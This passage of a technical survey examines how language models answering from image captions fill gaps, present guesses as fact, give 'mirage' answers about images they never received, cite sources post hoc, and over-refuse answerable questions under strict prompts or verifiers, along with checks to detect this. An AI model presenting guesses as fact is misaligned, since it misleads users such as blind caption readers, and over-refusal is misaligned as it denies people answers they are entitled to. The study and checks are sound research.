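| 3 closed models | answer the question | 16.3 | 98.0 |
| | judge whether it is answerable | 94.9 | 68.4 |

Asking for a judgement reveals much more of the doubt, but it also led the closed models to wrongly reject nearly a third of the answerable questions.

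He and Chen could distinguish the two kinds of question using Qwen2.5-VL-3B's activations, with an AUC of 0.90, even when the model was only asked to answer. They then trained the model to decide whether a question was answerable before responding. On their own test, the share of questions that it rightly chose to answer or decline rose from 56.7% to 86.3%. This measure does not check whether the answers were correct. On two other benchmarks, the share rose only from 53.3% to 56.8% and from 50.6% to 55.4%, so the training probably taught the model more about this type of question than about missing evidence in general.

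These results only partly carry over to captioning, because a captioner can leave out an uncertain detail, while a model answering a question has to address what was asked. Both studies also treat evidence as either sufficient or insufficient, but uncertainty in captioning is often partial, as with the husky at 0.55. Question-aware captioning is closer to the tests, because the question likewise pushes the captioner to describe a detail even when it is hidden.

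TRAPSBench does report answers that resemble false statements in captions. Pramono and colleagues examined about 100 unsupported answers from each of six models, and 87% to 99% of them described things that the video did not show, so the models were not just making risky predictions about how the dice would fall.

Hsu and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They trained classifiers on captioners' activations to detect invented objects. Using a middle layer, they caught 49% to 75% of invented objects while flagging about 10% of real ones. The activations therefore contain information about likely errors that the captions leave out. But for some captioners, classifiers that worked without the image did nearly as well, so part of this signal reflects which objects captioners typically invent and may not reflect uncertainty about the particular image.

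### Attaching a confidence to each statement

The most direct remedy is to give each statement a probability, for example "a dog (0.99), a husky (0.55)". A reader model can then repeat the first statement and qualify the second. If an answer depends on two independent statements at 0.9 each, the model can also calculate that both are right only 81% of the time.

A captioner's uncertainty is hard to measure. The probability it gives the token "husky" depends on word choice as well as on how likely the dog is to be a husky. It may give the token only 0.5, even when it gives other breeds almost no probability, because "dog" would have been an equally good word. Asking the captioner to state its confidence as a number avoids this problem, but *It's trained by non-disabled people* cites work showing that VLMs have difficulty expressing their internal uncertainty in words.

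A builder should check the captioner's confidence scores against labelled images. If only 75 of 100 statements marked 0.9 are true, the system should show 0.75. The builder needs a few hundred checked statements for this, and has to repeat the check when the captioner or the type of image changes. The scores also make captions longer and harder to read, so it may be enough to mark only the statements that score below some threshold.

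### Comparing several captions

Another way to recover the probabilities is to have the captioner describe the same image several times, sampling tokens at random. If it always names a breed and gives "husky" a probability of 0.55, about five or six captions in ten will say "husky". All ten will say it only 0.25% of the time, compared with 90% of the time if the probability is 0.99. Smaller doubts are easier to miss, since at a probability of 0.90 all ten captions still say "husky" 35% of the time.

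Chan and colleagues built IC3 on this idea. They sampled ten captions per image and had GPT-3, which did not see the image, summarise them in one sentence. They told GPT-3 that the captions might be incorrect and asked it to identify anything it was not sure of. One resulting caption describes a cake that could also be a stack of pancakes.

Human raters judged the IC3 caption more correct than the original caption from the captioner OFA 49% of the time, and the original more correct 34% of the time. With the stronger captioner BLIP-2, the figures were 44% and 43%, not a statistically significant difference. Without the instructions about uncertainty, the summaries seldom contained hedges, and raters found them less helpful and less correct. However, the prompt starts each summary with "I'm not sure, but the image is likely of", so some hedges may come from the prompt rather than from disagreement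 among the captions. The ratings don't show whether the hedges applied to the right details.

The summary can also turn doubt into a new false statement. Chan and colleagues found that if half of the captions mention a dog and half a cat, the language model may report both animals. Passing on the counts, as in "one animal, called a dog in five captions and a cat in five", would prevent this. Only captions that contradict a detail should count as disagreement, since a caption that doesn't mention the animal is no evidence against a dog.

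Sampling requires generating ten captions instead of one. Summarising them added about 1.1 cents per image to the cost with GPT-3 and 0.1 cents with GPT-3.5, at 2023 prices. The captions also share the captioner's weaknesses, so all ten may give the same wrong species. Chan and colleagues suggested that a summariser with access to the image could solve many of these problems. However, CapMAS checks its claims against the image and still leaves some false ones in.

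### Adding "not visible" entries

A caption can also state what the image leaves uncertain, for example "contents of the drawer: not visible". This distinguishes a hidden detail from one the captioner forgot, and gives the language model a reason to decline to answer instead of guessing. The wording must be precise, because "no spoons visible" suggests that there are none when it describes an open table, but not when it describes a closed drawer.

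Someone has to decide in advance which details get an entry, and a long list can make the rest of the caption worse. When Yang and colleagues gave captioners the CaptionQA categories as a list of topics, scores fell by 10.8 points on average compared with a plain request for a long caption, with drops in 23 of the 25 categories. The captioners tended to fill in the list like a form, with little detail under each heading. The prompt told them to skip topics that did not apply, so this did not test "not visible" entries. It is still a good reason to ask for the description first and for a short list of entries separately.

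The captioner may also mark too many details as "not visible", as the closed models did when He and Chen asked them to judge questions. Permission to say "I don't know" raised false refusals in all 16 models that Pramono and colleagues tested. The rise was less than five percentage points in 14 of them, but in the small Gemma 4 E4B false refusals went from 2.8% to 25.6%. A builder can measure this problem by testing the captioner on plainly visible details and counting how often it marks them as "not visible".

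Automatic checks may remove the entries. In tests by Hsu and colleagues, CHAIR counted 30% to 68% of objects as invented when captions said they were absent, as in "no cars are visible", and one detector flagged nearly all such denials. The trained classifiers flagged more than half of the hedges in captions from the newer models. A filter that checks captions for invented objects has to treat "no cars", "possibly a car" and "a car" as different claims.

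## How the reader model fills the gaps

When a caption does not settle a question, the reader model often answers anyway. It has learned from its training text what kitchens, invoices and street scenes usually contain, and it gives the answer that best fits the caption and that knowledge. The answer may well be right, but it is usually worded as if the caption had stated the fact.

### The likeliest answer

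The data processing inequality limits how much information an answer can carry about the image. Accuracy has a separate limit. For a caption c and a question q, let P(a | c, q) be the probability that a is the right answer, taken over all the images that would receive that caption. A reader model that has only the caption cannot be right more often than

maxₐ P(a | c, q),

the probability of the likeliest answer. If the caption settles the question, this ceiling is 100%.

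Take "several jars" again, from a captioner with slightly different habits from the earlier one. When it writes the phrase, the photograph has three jars 10% of the time, four 25%, five 40%, six 20% and seven 5%. The best a reader model can do is answer "five" every time, which is right 40% of the time and wrong 60%. A more capable language model can't improve on this, because the number is not in the text. A model that picks its answers at random in these same proportions does worse, and is right only 27.5% of the time:

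0.10² + 0.25² + 0.40² + 0.20² + 0.05² = 0.275.

Each of these answers reads like a report of what is in the image. The model wrote "There are five jars on the shelf" as a guess, but it would have written the same sentence if the caption had mentioned five jars.

The ceiling for a set of questions is the average of the ceilings for the individual questions. Suppose captions settle 70 of 100 questions, and the most likely answer to each of the other 30 has a probability of 40%. A reader model that declines to answer those 30 scores 70%. One that guesses the most likely answer to each scores 82% on average, because it gets 12 of the 30 right, but it also gives 18 wrong answers.

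Actual reader models often score below the ceiling because they haven't learned the captioner's habits. If a model has learned from its training text that "several" usually means three, it will answer "three" and be right 10% of the time.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, give a formal account of a closely related case, a VLM that answers a question about an image it did not receive. They suppose that the model averages over the images that its training makes likely for that question:

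p(a | q, no image) = ∫ p(a | q, v) p̂(v | q) dv,

where v is a possible image and p̂(v | q) is how likely the training data make it. The result, they argue, is close to what the model would answer if it had the single likeliest image in front of it. The averaging is an assumption, and they did not observe it inside a model. The account extends naturally to a reader model if p̂(v | q) becomes p̂(v | q, c). The words "several jars" rule out pictures with no jars or one, and the model's training determines which of the remaining pictures it treats as likely.

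The most likely image in this sense need not be an ordinary one. Ahmed and colleagues note that images enter training data because they are noteworthy, and that people ask questions because there is something to see. They connect this with Asadi and colleagues' result that answers about missing images lean towards alarming findings. A reader model might therefore report a nonexistent fault in a machine, as well as miss a real one.

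### What a human reader can notice

A human reader who sees the caption "several jars" and the answer "five" may notice that the caption gives no number, so the model must have guessed. But the caption and answer would be the same whether the shelf held five jars or four, so the reader cannot tell from them whether the guess is among the 40% that are right or the 60% that are wrong.

Noticing the reader model's guess takes work when the caption has 350 words, or when the answer combines several phrases from the caption with general knowledge. Many applications display only the answer, so their users can't check it against the caption.

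Checking whether the answer sounds plausible doesn't help much either. The reader model produced "five" because it was plausible, and the human reader has roughly the same general knowledge. An odd answer such as "forty-one jars" is more likely to make someone suspicious, but it probably came from the caption, since the model would be unlikely to guess that number.

Ahmed and colleagues describe the same difficulty with radiology reports, invoice fields and the actions of AI agents. The person or program checking these usually did not see the model's input, so checking is easy only when the output indicates that evidence is missing. Access to the image doesn't fully solve the problem. People in the 2018 study by Bucher and colleagues had both the image and the text but caught only 36% of the invented labels.

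Blind people who rely on automatic captions are in much the same position as this human reader. For *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017) held sessions with six blind or visually impaired people and found that they put a lot of trust in the captions. When a caption did not fit the post containing the image, participants tended to invent details that reconciled the two.

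MacLeod and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 100 blind or visually impaired people. Participants were more likely to blame a mismatch on the caption when its wording stressed the chance that it was wrong rather than the chance that it was right. The captions were from 2017, and participants received them directly, without a reader model. But they filled the gaps themselves much as a reader model does, and an answer that already hid the mismatch would give them even less reason for doubt.

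### The empty-caption test

The simplest way to measure this behaviour is to give the reader model a blank caption, so that any answer it gives about the image is a guess. When Yang and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-72B, it chose "cannot answer" at most 92.61% of the time. It guessed in the remaining cases, which made up at least one in fourteen.

This figure probably excludes yes/no questions, which have no "cannot answer" option. The yes/no questions about natural images make up nearly 10% of CaptionQA by themselves, so including them would have capped the rate at about 90%.

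The test conditions also made declining more likely. The list of answers included an option to decline, the caption was completely blank, and Yang and colleagues had picked this reader model partly because it did well on the test. A builder can run the same test on another reader model by sending it the application's own questions with an empty caption and counting how often it answers instead of declining. Using the application's exact prompt matters because a prompt that doesn't mention declining may produce many more guesses.

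### Admitted failures and wrong answers

With real captions, a reader model can fail by declining to answer, in which case the user knows to look elsewhere, or by giving a wrong answer with no sign that it is wrong. Yang and colleagues publish enough data to work out the share of each kind of failure. The table covers the questions about documents, using captions from the prompt for very long descriptions. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

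| Captioner | Right (%) | Declined (%) | Wrong (%) | Share of failures declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.1 | 3.1 | 7.8 | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.6 | 3.7 | 8.7 | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.7 | 8.2 | 9.1 | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 79.3 | 9.8 | 10.9 | 47% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 74.9 | 13.4 | 11.7 | 53% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 52.4 | 32.9 | 14.7 | 69% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 12.1 | 83.7 | 4.2 | 95% |

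LLaVA-1.5's captions leave out nearly everything the questions ask about, and the reader model reports that the information is missing in about 95% of its failures. With GPT-5's captions, it fails far less often, but it reports missing information in only about 28% of its failures, and the other 72% look like ordinary answers.

When the reader model answers, it is right about 92% of the time with GPT-5's captions and 74% of the time with LLaVA-1.5's, so the weaker captioner is not safer to rely on. But a builder who switches to a better captioner should not expect to notice the remaining failures as easily as the old ones.

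The same pattern appears when one captioner writes more. With very short captions from GPT-5, the reader model declined 66.0% of the document questions and answered 8.2% wrongly. With the default captions, which are many times longer, it declined only 2.5% but still answered 7.4% wrongly. The same change raised wrong answers from 6.5% to 10.8% for GPT-4o and from 3.6% to 15.6% for LLaVA-OneVision. Longer captions did turn many declined questions into right answers. Wrong answers may persist or increase because a longer caption mentions more subjects without covering them fully, which gives the reader model more to guess from. A longer caption also has more room for false statements.

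These percentages are approximate, because in a few rows the right and declined shares add up to over 100, by about one point at most. The subtraction doesn't work at all for natural images, because the cannot-answer rate seems to leave out the many yes/no questions about them.

Wrong answers can have causes other than guessing. The caption may contain a false statement, the reader model may have misread a true one, or occasionally the answer key may be wrong.

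The reader model also guesses some answers correctly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a caption may be underspecified even when the model answers correctly, because the model can use general knowledge for "filling in gaps". They still count such answers as successes, so their figures don't show how many correct answers were guesses. Finding out would require checking whether each caption contained the fact in question.

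### Asking the model to imagine the scene

A prompt can encourage a reader model to add details. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (Wang, Isola and Cheung, 2025) tested whether this helps. A small VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, captioned the images in MME, a set of yes/no questions, leaving out questions that required reading text in the image. The text-only model Qwen3-14B then answered 2,334 questions from the captions, once with neutral instructions and once with instructions to imagine seeing what the caption described. Its score was 64.78 with the neutral instructions and 67.14 with the instructions to imagine, a gain the researchers call small but significant. Scores on tasks such as calculation and translation did not improve.

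If the score is the percentage of right answers, the gain is about 55 more questions answered correctly. It could come from better use of what the caption contained or from better guesses about what it left out. It's impossible to tell which from yes/no questions, because the reader model has to choose an answer whether or not the caption contains the information.

When a language model is asked to imagine seeing what a caption describes, it can add details that the caption doesn't mention. Wang and colleagues gave the larger model, Qwen3-32B, a caption describing nasi goreng Pattaya, fried rice in a pouch of omelette. Asked to imagine seeing it, the model added soy sauce, chilli, and "toppings like shrimp, chicken, or vegetables". These are reasonable things to expect in the dish, but the photograph may show no shrimp.

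The details that the language model adds suit the scene. For each captioned photograph, the researchers checked how far the captions that Qwen3-32B represented as most similar to its caption matched the images that a vision model represented as most similar to the photograph. The two sets overlapped more when the prompt asked Qwen3-32B to imagine seeing the scene. Adding ten random visual words to each caption reduced the overlap, so the improvement came from details that fit the scene.

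That result concerns the general kind of scene. Adding shrimp to a description of fried rice can make it more like other descriptions of food, whether or not the plate has any. Imagining details also produced serious errors when the model did not recognise the subject. Given the caption "MOLA map of Suess", which refers to a map of Mars, it speculated about Narnia and Dr. Seuss.

Wang and colleagues warn that such prompts may encourage a model to invent perceptual details, which is acceptable in creative work but a problem where accuracy matters. In a captioning system, the prompt may raise the average score while making individual answers harder to trust. A builder trying it should test it on questions with a "cannot answer" option to see whether wrong answers increase along with right ones.

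### When models decline

Few studies measure how readily reader models decline to answer when a caption is incomplete, but more evidence exists on models that receive images. Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, took questions about scientific images and long documents and made about half of them unanswerable. They masked or blurred parts of an image, hid pages, added contradictory captions, or changed the question so that the material no longer answered it. The resulting benchmark has 2,079 questions.

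The study tested three VLMs in several arrangements. The standard prompt allowed a model to decline to answer but did not encourage it to. A stricter prompt described consequences for wrong answers. In a multi-agent arrangement, one model proposed an answer and a verifier either approved it or replaced it with "I don't know". The table gives the results on documents, and its multi-agent figures are also for the standard prompt.

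| Model | Arrangement | Unanswerable questions declined (%) | Answerable questions right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | standard prompt | 17.0 | 67.3 |
| | stricter prompt | 71.2 | 64.6 |
| | with a verifier | 85.2 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5 | standard prompt | 2.0 | 62.9 |
| | stricter prompt | 53.5 | 61.2 |
| | with a verifier | 69.4 | 55.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | standard prompt | 3.6 | 58.2 |
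| | stricter prompt | 37.9 | 59.8 |
| | with a verifier | 64.4 | 45.0 |

Under the standard prompt, the models answered at least 83% of the questions that had no supportable answer. On the scientific images, each of the three declined fewer than 5% of them. The stricter prompt offers the best trade-off in the table, since it raised the first column by 34 to 54 points and changed the second by less than three.

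The verifier led to more refusals, but it also rejected many good answers. With a verifier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got fewer than half of the answerable document questions right. Allowing the two agents up to three rounds of revisions did not improve the balance overall, and no arrangement exceeded 65% on both measures. Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that models need training in when to abstain, and that better prompts or additional agents won't be enough.

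In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each question ten times and was counted as declining when no answer won a majority. On the scientific images, this caught only 17.3% of the unanswerable questions. A model can make the same guess every time, like the reader model that always answers "five", so agreement between repeated answers is weak evidence that the answer came from the input.

How often the model declined to answer depended heavily on the kind of gap. In a separate analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5 under the stricter prompt, with step-by-step reasoning, the model declined 86.4% of the document questions whose evidence was missing and 37.6% of those with contradictory evidence. With scientific images, it declined 78.5% of the faulty questions and 26.2% of those where masking or cropping had removed part of the image. Madhusudhan and colleagues attribute the difference to models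 declining when a gap is obvious and trying to work around it when some of the evidence is still there.

An incomplete caption is probably one of the harder cases. "Several jars" names the right objects and omits only their number, so nothing appears to be missing. If reader models behave like these VLMs, they will decline to answer less often with such a caption than with a blank one, and the 92.61% from the empty-caption test will overstate how often they decline in practice.

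The CapProbe results suggested that reader models given the same captions also differ in how readily they decline to answer. Accuracy measured from captions is therefore hard to interpret without the cannot-answer rate.

### Answers about images the model never received

Some vision-language models answer questions about an image even when they receive a blank or unrelated one. Asadi and colleagues named this behaviour *mirage*. It differs from inventing a detail in a real picture because the whole answer is about an image the model never received.

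Ahmed and colleagues tested models for mirage answers with 1,000 groups of questions from ten fields, including chest X-rays, documents and video frames. They asked each question with the right image, a black image, a wrong image from the same field and a wrong image from another field. Before any special training, the models gave mirage answers to 45.0% to 88.2% of the questions with black or wrong images. GPT-5.5 judged the answers using captions of the images the models had received, and the researchers validated its judgements against 420 human labels.

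One paper attributes this gap-filling to training. A model that ignores images does worse in training than one that uses them, but only by I(A; V | Q), the information that the image V adds about the answer A once the question Q is known. This is small when the wording of a question nearly gives away its answer. On 46.1% of the paper's questions, at least one of five commercial models was right without the image. Ordinary training data also never pair a question with a missing or mismatched image, so a model sees no examples of when to decline.

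The researchers supplied such examples by training the models on questions with their right images, and on the same questions with black or wrong images, where the correct response was a refusal. Together with an earlier stage that taught the models to match images to questions, this greatly reduced the mirage rate, to between 2.9% and 18.1%. The remaining cases mostly involved wrong images from the same field. Training on general refusals did not produce this reduction. However, the models also declined some questions with the right image, and for one model the share it declined varied from 3.5% to 25.0% between training runs that differed only in their random seed.

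A similar approach might work for reader models. A builder could take captions that contain a fact, remove the sentence that states it, and train the reader model to answer when given the full caption and decline when given the shortened one. The experiments used images, so they don't show how well this would work with text.

The option to decline may explain much of the difference between these results and the empty-caption test. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on questions about short videos, including 631 that the videos did not contain enough evidence to answer. When the prompt asked only for a brief answer and there was no video, GPT-6.1 Terra declined 5.2% of these questions and Gemini 3.8 Flash declined 15.8%. Qwen2.5-72B, an older text-only model, declined at most 92.61% of its questions with a blank caption, but "cannot answer"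 was one of its listed choices. The models and questions are too different for a strict comparison.

Removing the video made some models decline less often, though four of the ten declined more often. GPT-6.1 Terra declined 47.9% of the same questions with the video and fewer without it. With the video, it could see, for example, that a label was too blurred to read. Without the video, it had only the question, and a question about the text on a label implies that there is text to read.

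A wrong caption can cause more trouble than a missing one. If an agent's memory returns the caption for the wrong shelf, the reader model has no image to check it against. Its answer may match the caption and still be wrong about the shelf the user asked about.

### When a guess is good enough

Filling gaps also makes captions useful, because a caption can't list everything that follows from it. People who read captions draw the same kind of inference. When GPT-3 answered that snow can fall at up to 32 degrees Fahrenheit, it supplied a fact that no captioner should have to write down. General knowledge covers snow, string quartets or fried rice in general, but relying on it becomes risky when the question is about how a particular plate of rice differs from others.

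Questions about videos offer some evidence of how well models infer what they cannot see. Zhang and colleagues labelled 429 of their questions *guessable*, meaning that the video does not show the answer but contains clues that narrow it down. In one clip, a worker scrapes a patch of floor next to finished flooring, which suggests what work will follow. GPT-6.1 Terra gave an answer that fitted the clues on 85.5% of the guessable questions. This is not an accuracy rate, because an answer can fit the clues and still be false. The model presented its answer as a guess on only 3.3% of the guessable questions and as fact on the rest.

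Whether a guess is good enough depends partly on what the answer is for. Suppose a shop has 1,000 photographs of shelves whose captions mention "several jars", in the proportions given earlier. If the reader model always answers "five", the estimated total is 5,000 jars. This is only 3% above the true total of 4,850, even though the model is wrong about 600 of the shelves. That may be fine for ordering lids. But the same answers are useless for finding shelves that are running low, because the 100 shelves with only three jars also get the answer "five".

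Guessing also works badly when people are looking for something rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 photographs show an open valve. The captioner mentions that the valve is open in ten of these, and writes only "a valve" for the other 990 photographs. The reader model answers "closed" whenever the caption doesn't give the state. It is right on 990 photographs, or 99%, but misses half of the open valves.

A more intelligent reader model would not help here. Of the 990 photographs whose captions mention only "a valve", 980 show a closed valve, so "closed" is the best answer available, but it misses ten of the valves the inspection was meant to find. Declining to answer would avoid those errors, but someone would then have to check all 990 photographs to find the ten. A builder should therefore measure how many of the unusual cases the system finds, separately from its overall accuracy.

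A model can give its best answer and mark it as a guess, as in "probably five; the caption gives no exact number", instead of stating the guess as fact or refusing to answer. When Zhang and colleagues offered this option in the prompt, GPT-6.1 Terra gave an appropriate guess on 49.8% of the guessable questions, up from 3.3%. It also refused to answer 19.6% of them, and Gemini 3.8 Flash refused 34.8%.

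Training can teach a smaller model to make hedged guesses. With the same prompt, Qwen3-VL-8B guessed appropriately on 1.6% of the guessable questions at first, and on 40.4% after Zhang and colleagues trained it with hedged guesses as the correct response. It declined about 87% of the unanswerable questions both before and after this training. When they instead trained the model to refuse whenever the evidence was incomplete, it declined 99.2% of the unanswerable questions, but also 91.6% of the guessable ones and 15.7% of those that the video fully answered.

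## Checking whether an answer came from the caption

CaptionQA has an answer key, so Yang and colleagues could tell whether a caption led the reader model to the right answer, a wrong one or neither. A system in use has no answer key, but its builder can compare each answer with the caption. An answer is *supported* if the caption states or implies it, *contradicted* if the caption implies it is false, and *guessed* if the caption does not settle the question. A supported answer is still wrong if the caption is wrong, and a guessed answer may be right.

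Five checks help with the sorting. The first three use only text.

| Check | What it catches | What passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Have the reader model quote the words that support its answer, and test whether they entail it | answers with no basis in the caption; misreadings | false caption statements; guesses that look like fair inferences |
| Delete those words and ask again | answers the model would give without them | false caption statements; guesses prompted by the deleted words |
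| Ask with no caption | answers the model gives whatever the image shows | false caption statements; guesses prompted by the rest of the caption |
| Use captions of paired images that differ only in the fact asked about | facts the captioner tends to omit or get wrong | mistakes peculiar to one photograph |
| Compare a random sample of answers with the images | any error the checker can see | errors outside the sample; errors the checker overlooks |

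### Quoting the supporting words

The builder prompts the reader model to accompany each answer with the exact words of the caption that settle the question, or "none". A short program checks that the quotation appears in the caption. A second model, the judge, then decides whether the quotation entails the answer, meaning that the answer must be true if the quotation is. For example, "several jars" entails that there is more than one jar, but not that there are five.

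The program should tolerate differences in formatting. In *TenetBench* (2026), which tests language models against professional codes of ethics, a judge model quoted from the answers it was assessing. An exact search found only 62.3% of its 1,343 quotations. Ignoring formatting symbols and accepting shortened or reordered quotations raised this to 93.7%, leaving 85 quotations that were not in the text. Shortening a quotation can reverse its meaning, as when "cars are visible" is taken from "no cars are visible", so the judge should see the whole sentence.

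Models often quote a source accurately but quote too little of it to support their claims. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer 222 clinical questions and support each claim with a quotation from medical guidelines. Claude Opus 5 gave exact quotations for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. The best model, GPT-5-mini, reached 78.3%. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the figure for Claude Opus 5 rose to 85.1%.

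An inadequate quotation is therefore weak evidence of a guess. If the quoted words don't settle the question, the judge should read the whole caption and pick out any words that do. A missing quotation can also mislead when the reader model is small. Three of the smaller models that Zhang and colleagues tested gave no exact quotation for more than 40% of their claims.

The judge makes mistakes too. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (Bouke, 2026) compares several methods of finding unsupported sentences in answers based on text documents. The table gives the AUC for each method.

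| Method | Mixed tasks (RAGTruth) | Meeting summaries (TofuEval) | Short answers (RAGBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small entailment model | 0.721 | 0.727 | 0.636 |
| MiniCheck, a trained fact-checker | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| Language model with 14 billion parameters as judge | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |
| Comparing the sentence's probability with and without the documents | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |

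A language model was the best judge in all three tests, but every method did worst on short answers, which caption systems usually produce. The short-answer questions also had the longest documents, and about a quarter of the cases had text cut off, so answers based on captions may be easier to judge.

The judge's instructions should be strict. The prompt in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) allows a verdict of "supported" only when the cited passages establish the whole claim. It also requires checking quantifiers, negation and modality, which includes hedges. Under such a rule, a caption that says "possibly a husky" does not support the answer "a husky".

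Adding more judges is not enough to make their verdicts reliable. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) argues that a jury of models that disagree still has no reliable reference, and recommends measuring judges against correct labels. A builder can do this by labeling a few hundred pairs of captions and answers by hand and counting how often the judge wrongly accepts or rejects an answer.

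Most of this evidence comes from text documents, but *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) tested entailment judgements on sources that were not all text. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 73.1 on 917 examples. A caption is a short text, so the results for documents probably apply in part, but vague words such as "several" and "near" may be harder to judge than a plainly invented fact.

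### Deleting the quoted words

A model may quote text that entails its answer even though the answer came from somewhere else. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) describes a model that answers from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cites a document that happens to contain the same fact.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a model can be led to cite the wrong passage. A model with 7 billion parameters answered questions from five text passages and cited one for each sentence. The researchers then copied four words of an answer into a passage the model had not cited, and asked again. On a set of questions answered from Wikipedia, the model cited the altered passage for 52 of 371 claims, although the passage that supported the claim was still there.

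To test whether the answer depends on the quotation, the builder deletes the quoted words, along with any other mention of the same fact, and asks again in a new conversation. If the model answered "five" because the caption mentioned five jars, it should decline or give another number. If it still answers "five", it may have been guessing. *SelfCite* (2025) includes a reverse test, which keeps only the quoted words and checks whether they are enough to produce the answer.

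However, an unchanged answer is only weak evidence that the answer didn't come from the caption. Lei and Liu (2026), in *SELD*, deleted a key sentence from a text and, in a separate test, an unimportant sentence of the same length. In 63% to 78% of cases, the answer stayed the same both times. The model may have already known the answer, or another sentence may have supported it. Language models are less likely to already know a detail of a particular image, such as how many jars are on a shelf, so the share of unchanged answers may be lower for captions, but the study tested only text.

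A changed answer can also mislead, because any edit to the input may change a model's answer. *Why Neighborhoods Matter* (2026) therefore compares removing the cited evidence with removing the same amount of other material. The builder of a caption system can likewise delete an unrelated phrase of the same length as the quotation. If that also changes the answer, the change seen after deleting the quotation is only weak evidence that the model relied on it.

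Lei and Liu also found a more sensitive signal for open models, whose internal scores are available. Let z be the list of scores that a model gives the possible first tokens of its answer when it has the full text, and z′ the list after the deletion. Their measure is

1 − ρ(z, z′),

where ρ is the correlation between the two lists. It can rise even when the top answer stays the same. Among pairs with unchanged answers, it was higher for the deletion of the key sentence 82.7% of the time, compared with 53.9% for a measure based on the original answer's probability. Chance is 50%.

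The next check removes the whole caption and asks the question again, applying the no-caption baseline to a single question. If the model still answers "closed" when it has been told nothing about the valve, it would probably give that answer for any valve. This check can miss a guess such as "five" based on "several jars", because without the caption the model may not know there are jars to count and so may not repeat the guess.

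If the answer stays the same after either deletion, someone should reread the caption before calling the answer a guess. Suppose the caption mentions "a yellow banana" and the model answers "yellow" with or without those words. The caption supports this answer, but the model will probably also answer "yellow" when a caption leaves out the colour of a green banana, so the builder should look more closely at other answers about colour.

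### Asking the model for its source

A builder might instead ask the reader model whether its answer came from the caption or from general knowledge. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) studied such reports in four language models. Each model read a one-sentence document, answered a factual question, and then named its source. Asked for the capital of France, for example, a model would answer "Paris" and name the document if it stated that fact, or name its own knowledge if the document was about snow.

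After the model had answered, the researchers edited its cache, the stored results of its earlier processing. Removing or replacing the part of the cache for the document never changed the report. Replacing the part for the question and answer with one from another run, with the same words but a different kind of document, changed the report every time. These reports therefore depended on traces left by producing the answer rather than on a fresh reading of the document.

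That makes the reports more than an afterthought, but Afendulev and colleagues do not claim that the reports are generally accurate. They analysed only runs in which the model had first given the expected answer and report. The reports also don't show whether a model used a document or just had a suitable one available. The timing of the question may matter too. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models identified sources almost perfectly in single trials, but that the pattern changed when they were asked later in a conversation. It is therefore better for a builder to ask straight after the answer, in the same conversation.

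Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026), in *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether models can keep track of which kind of input a piece of information came from, which they call *source-modality monitoring*. They gave 11 open vision-language models a photograph with a caption describing a different scene, and asked either what was in the photograph or what was in the caption.

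Their score runs from −1, when every usable answer describes the wrong input, to 1, when every one describes the right input. Ten models scored above 0, and Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B came close to 1. But even the larger Qwen model made mistakes. When asked about a caption of a woman cooking, it gave the words on a building in the photograph.

When Hua and colleagues removed the word "Caption:" and the markers around the image, three of the best models still described the image reliably, but they reported the caption correctly only about as often as chance. The researchers suggest that a caption is hard to distinguish from the other text in a prompt. A reader model that gets a caption along with a web page or chat history may have the same difficulty, so the builder should label the caption clearly.

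The study does not show whether a reader model can identify which of its answers are guesses. Its models received both inputs, the two scenes were very different, and general knowledge was not one of the sources they could choose. In a caption system, a model's report of its source is probably most useful for choosing which answers to check first.

### Paired images

To find what the captioner missed, which the text checks cannot show, the builder needs pairs of photographs that differ in one fact, such as whether a jar on a shelf is open or closed. The captioner describes each photograph in a separate conversation, and the reader model answers the same question from each caption. If both captions are the same, the fact is lost in the strict sense.

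The score should count pairs, not photographs. A reader model that always answers "closed" is right on half the photographs but never on both photographs of a pair. One that picks at random gets both right a quarter of the time. Suppose the system gets both right in 28 of 40 pairs. If the captions convey the fact in a share s of the pairs and the model guesses at random in the rest, then

s + (1 − s)/4 = 0.70,

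so s is 0.60.

Reading the captions for the other 12 pairs shows where the system failed. The error came from the captioner if the captions omit the state of the jar or get it wrong, and from the reader model if they give it correctly.

Taking such photographs is easy for jars and valves but harder for street scenes. *VLM-SubtleBench* (2026) has about 13,000 questions on subtly different images, but its annotators had to describe at least one difference, not all of them, so some pairs may differ in other ways.

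An easier version changes one word in the caption instead, which tests the reader model but not the captioner. *CLASH* (2025) replaces one object or attribute with a plausible alternative, such as turning a red car blue, and leaves the rest of the caption unchanged. It excludes opposites such as open and closed, which a builder testing valves would have to allow. If the answer doesn't change to match the edit, the reader model isn't using the caption.

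### How many answers to check against images

The final check compares a random sample of answers with the original images. If the true error rate is p, the probability of finding no errors in 300 independent checks is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

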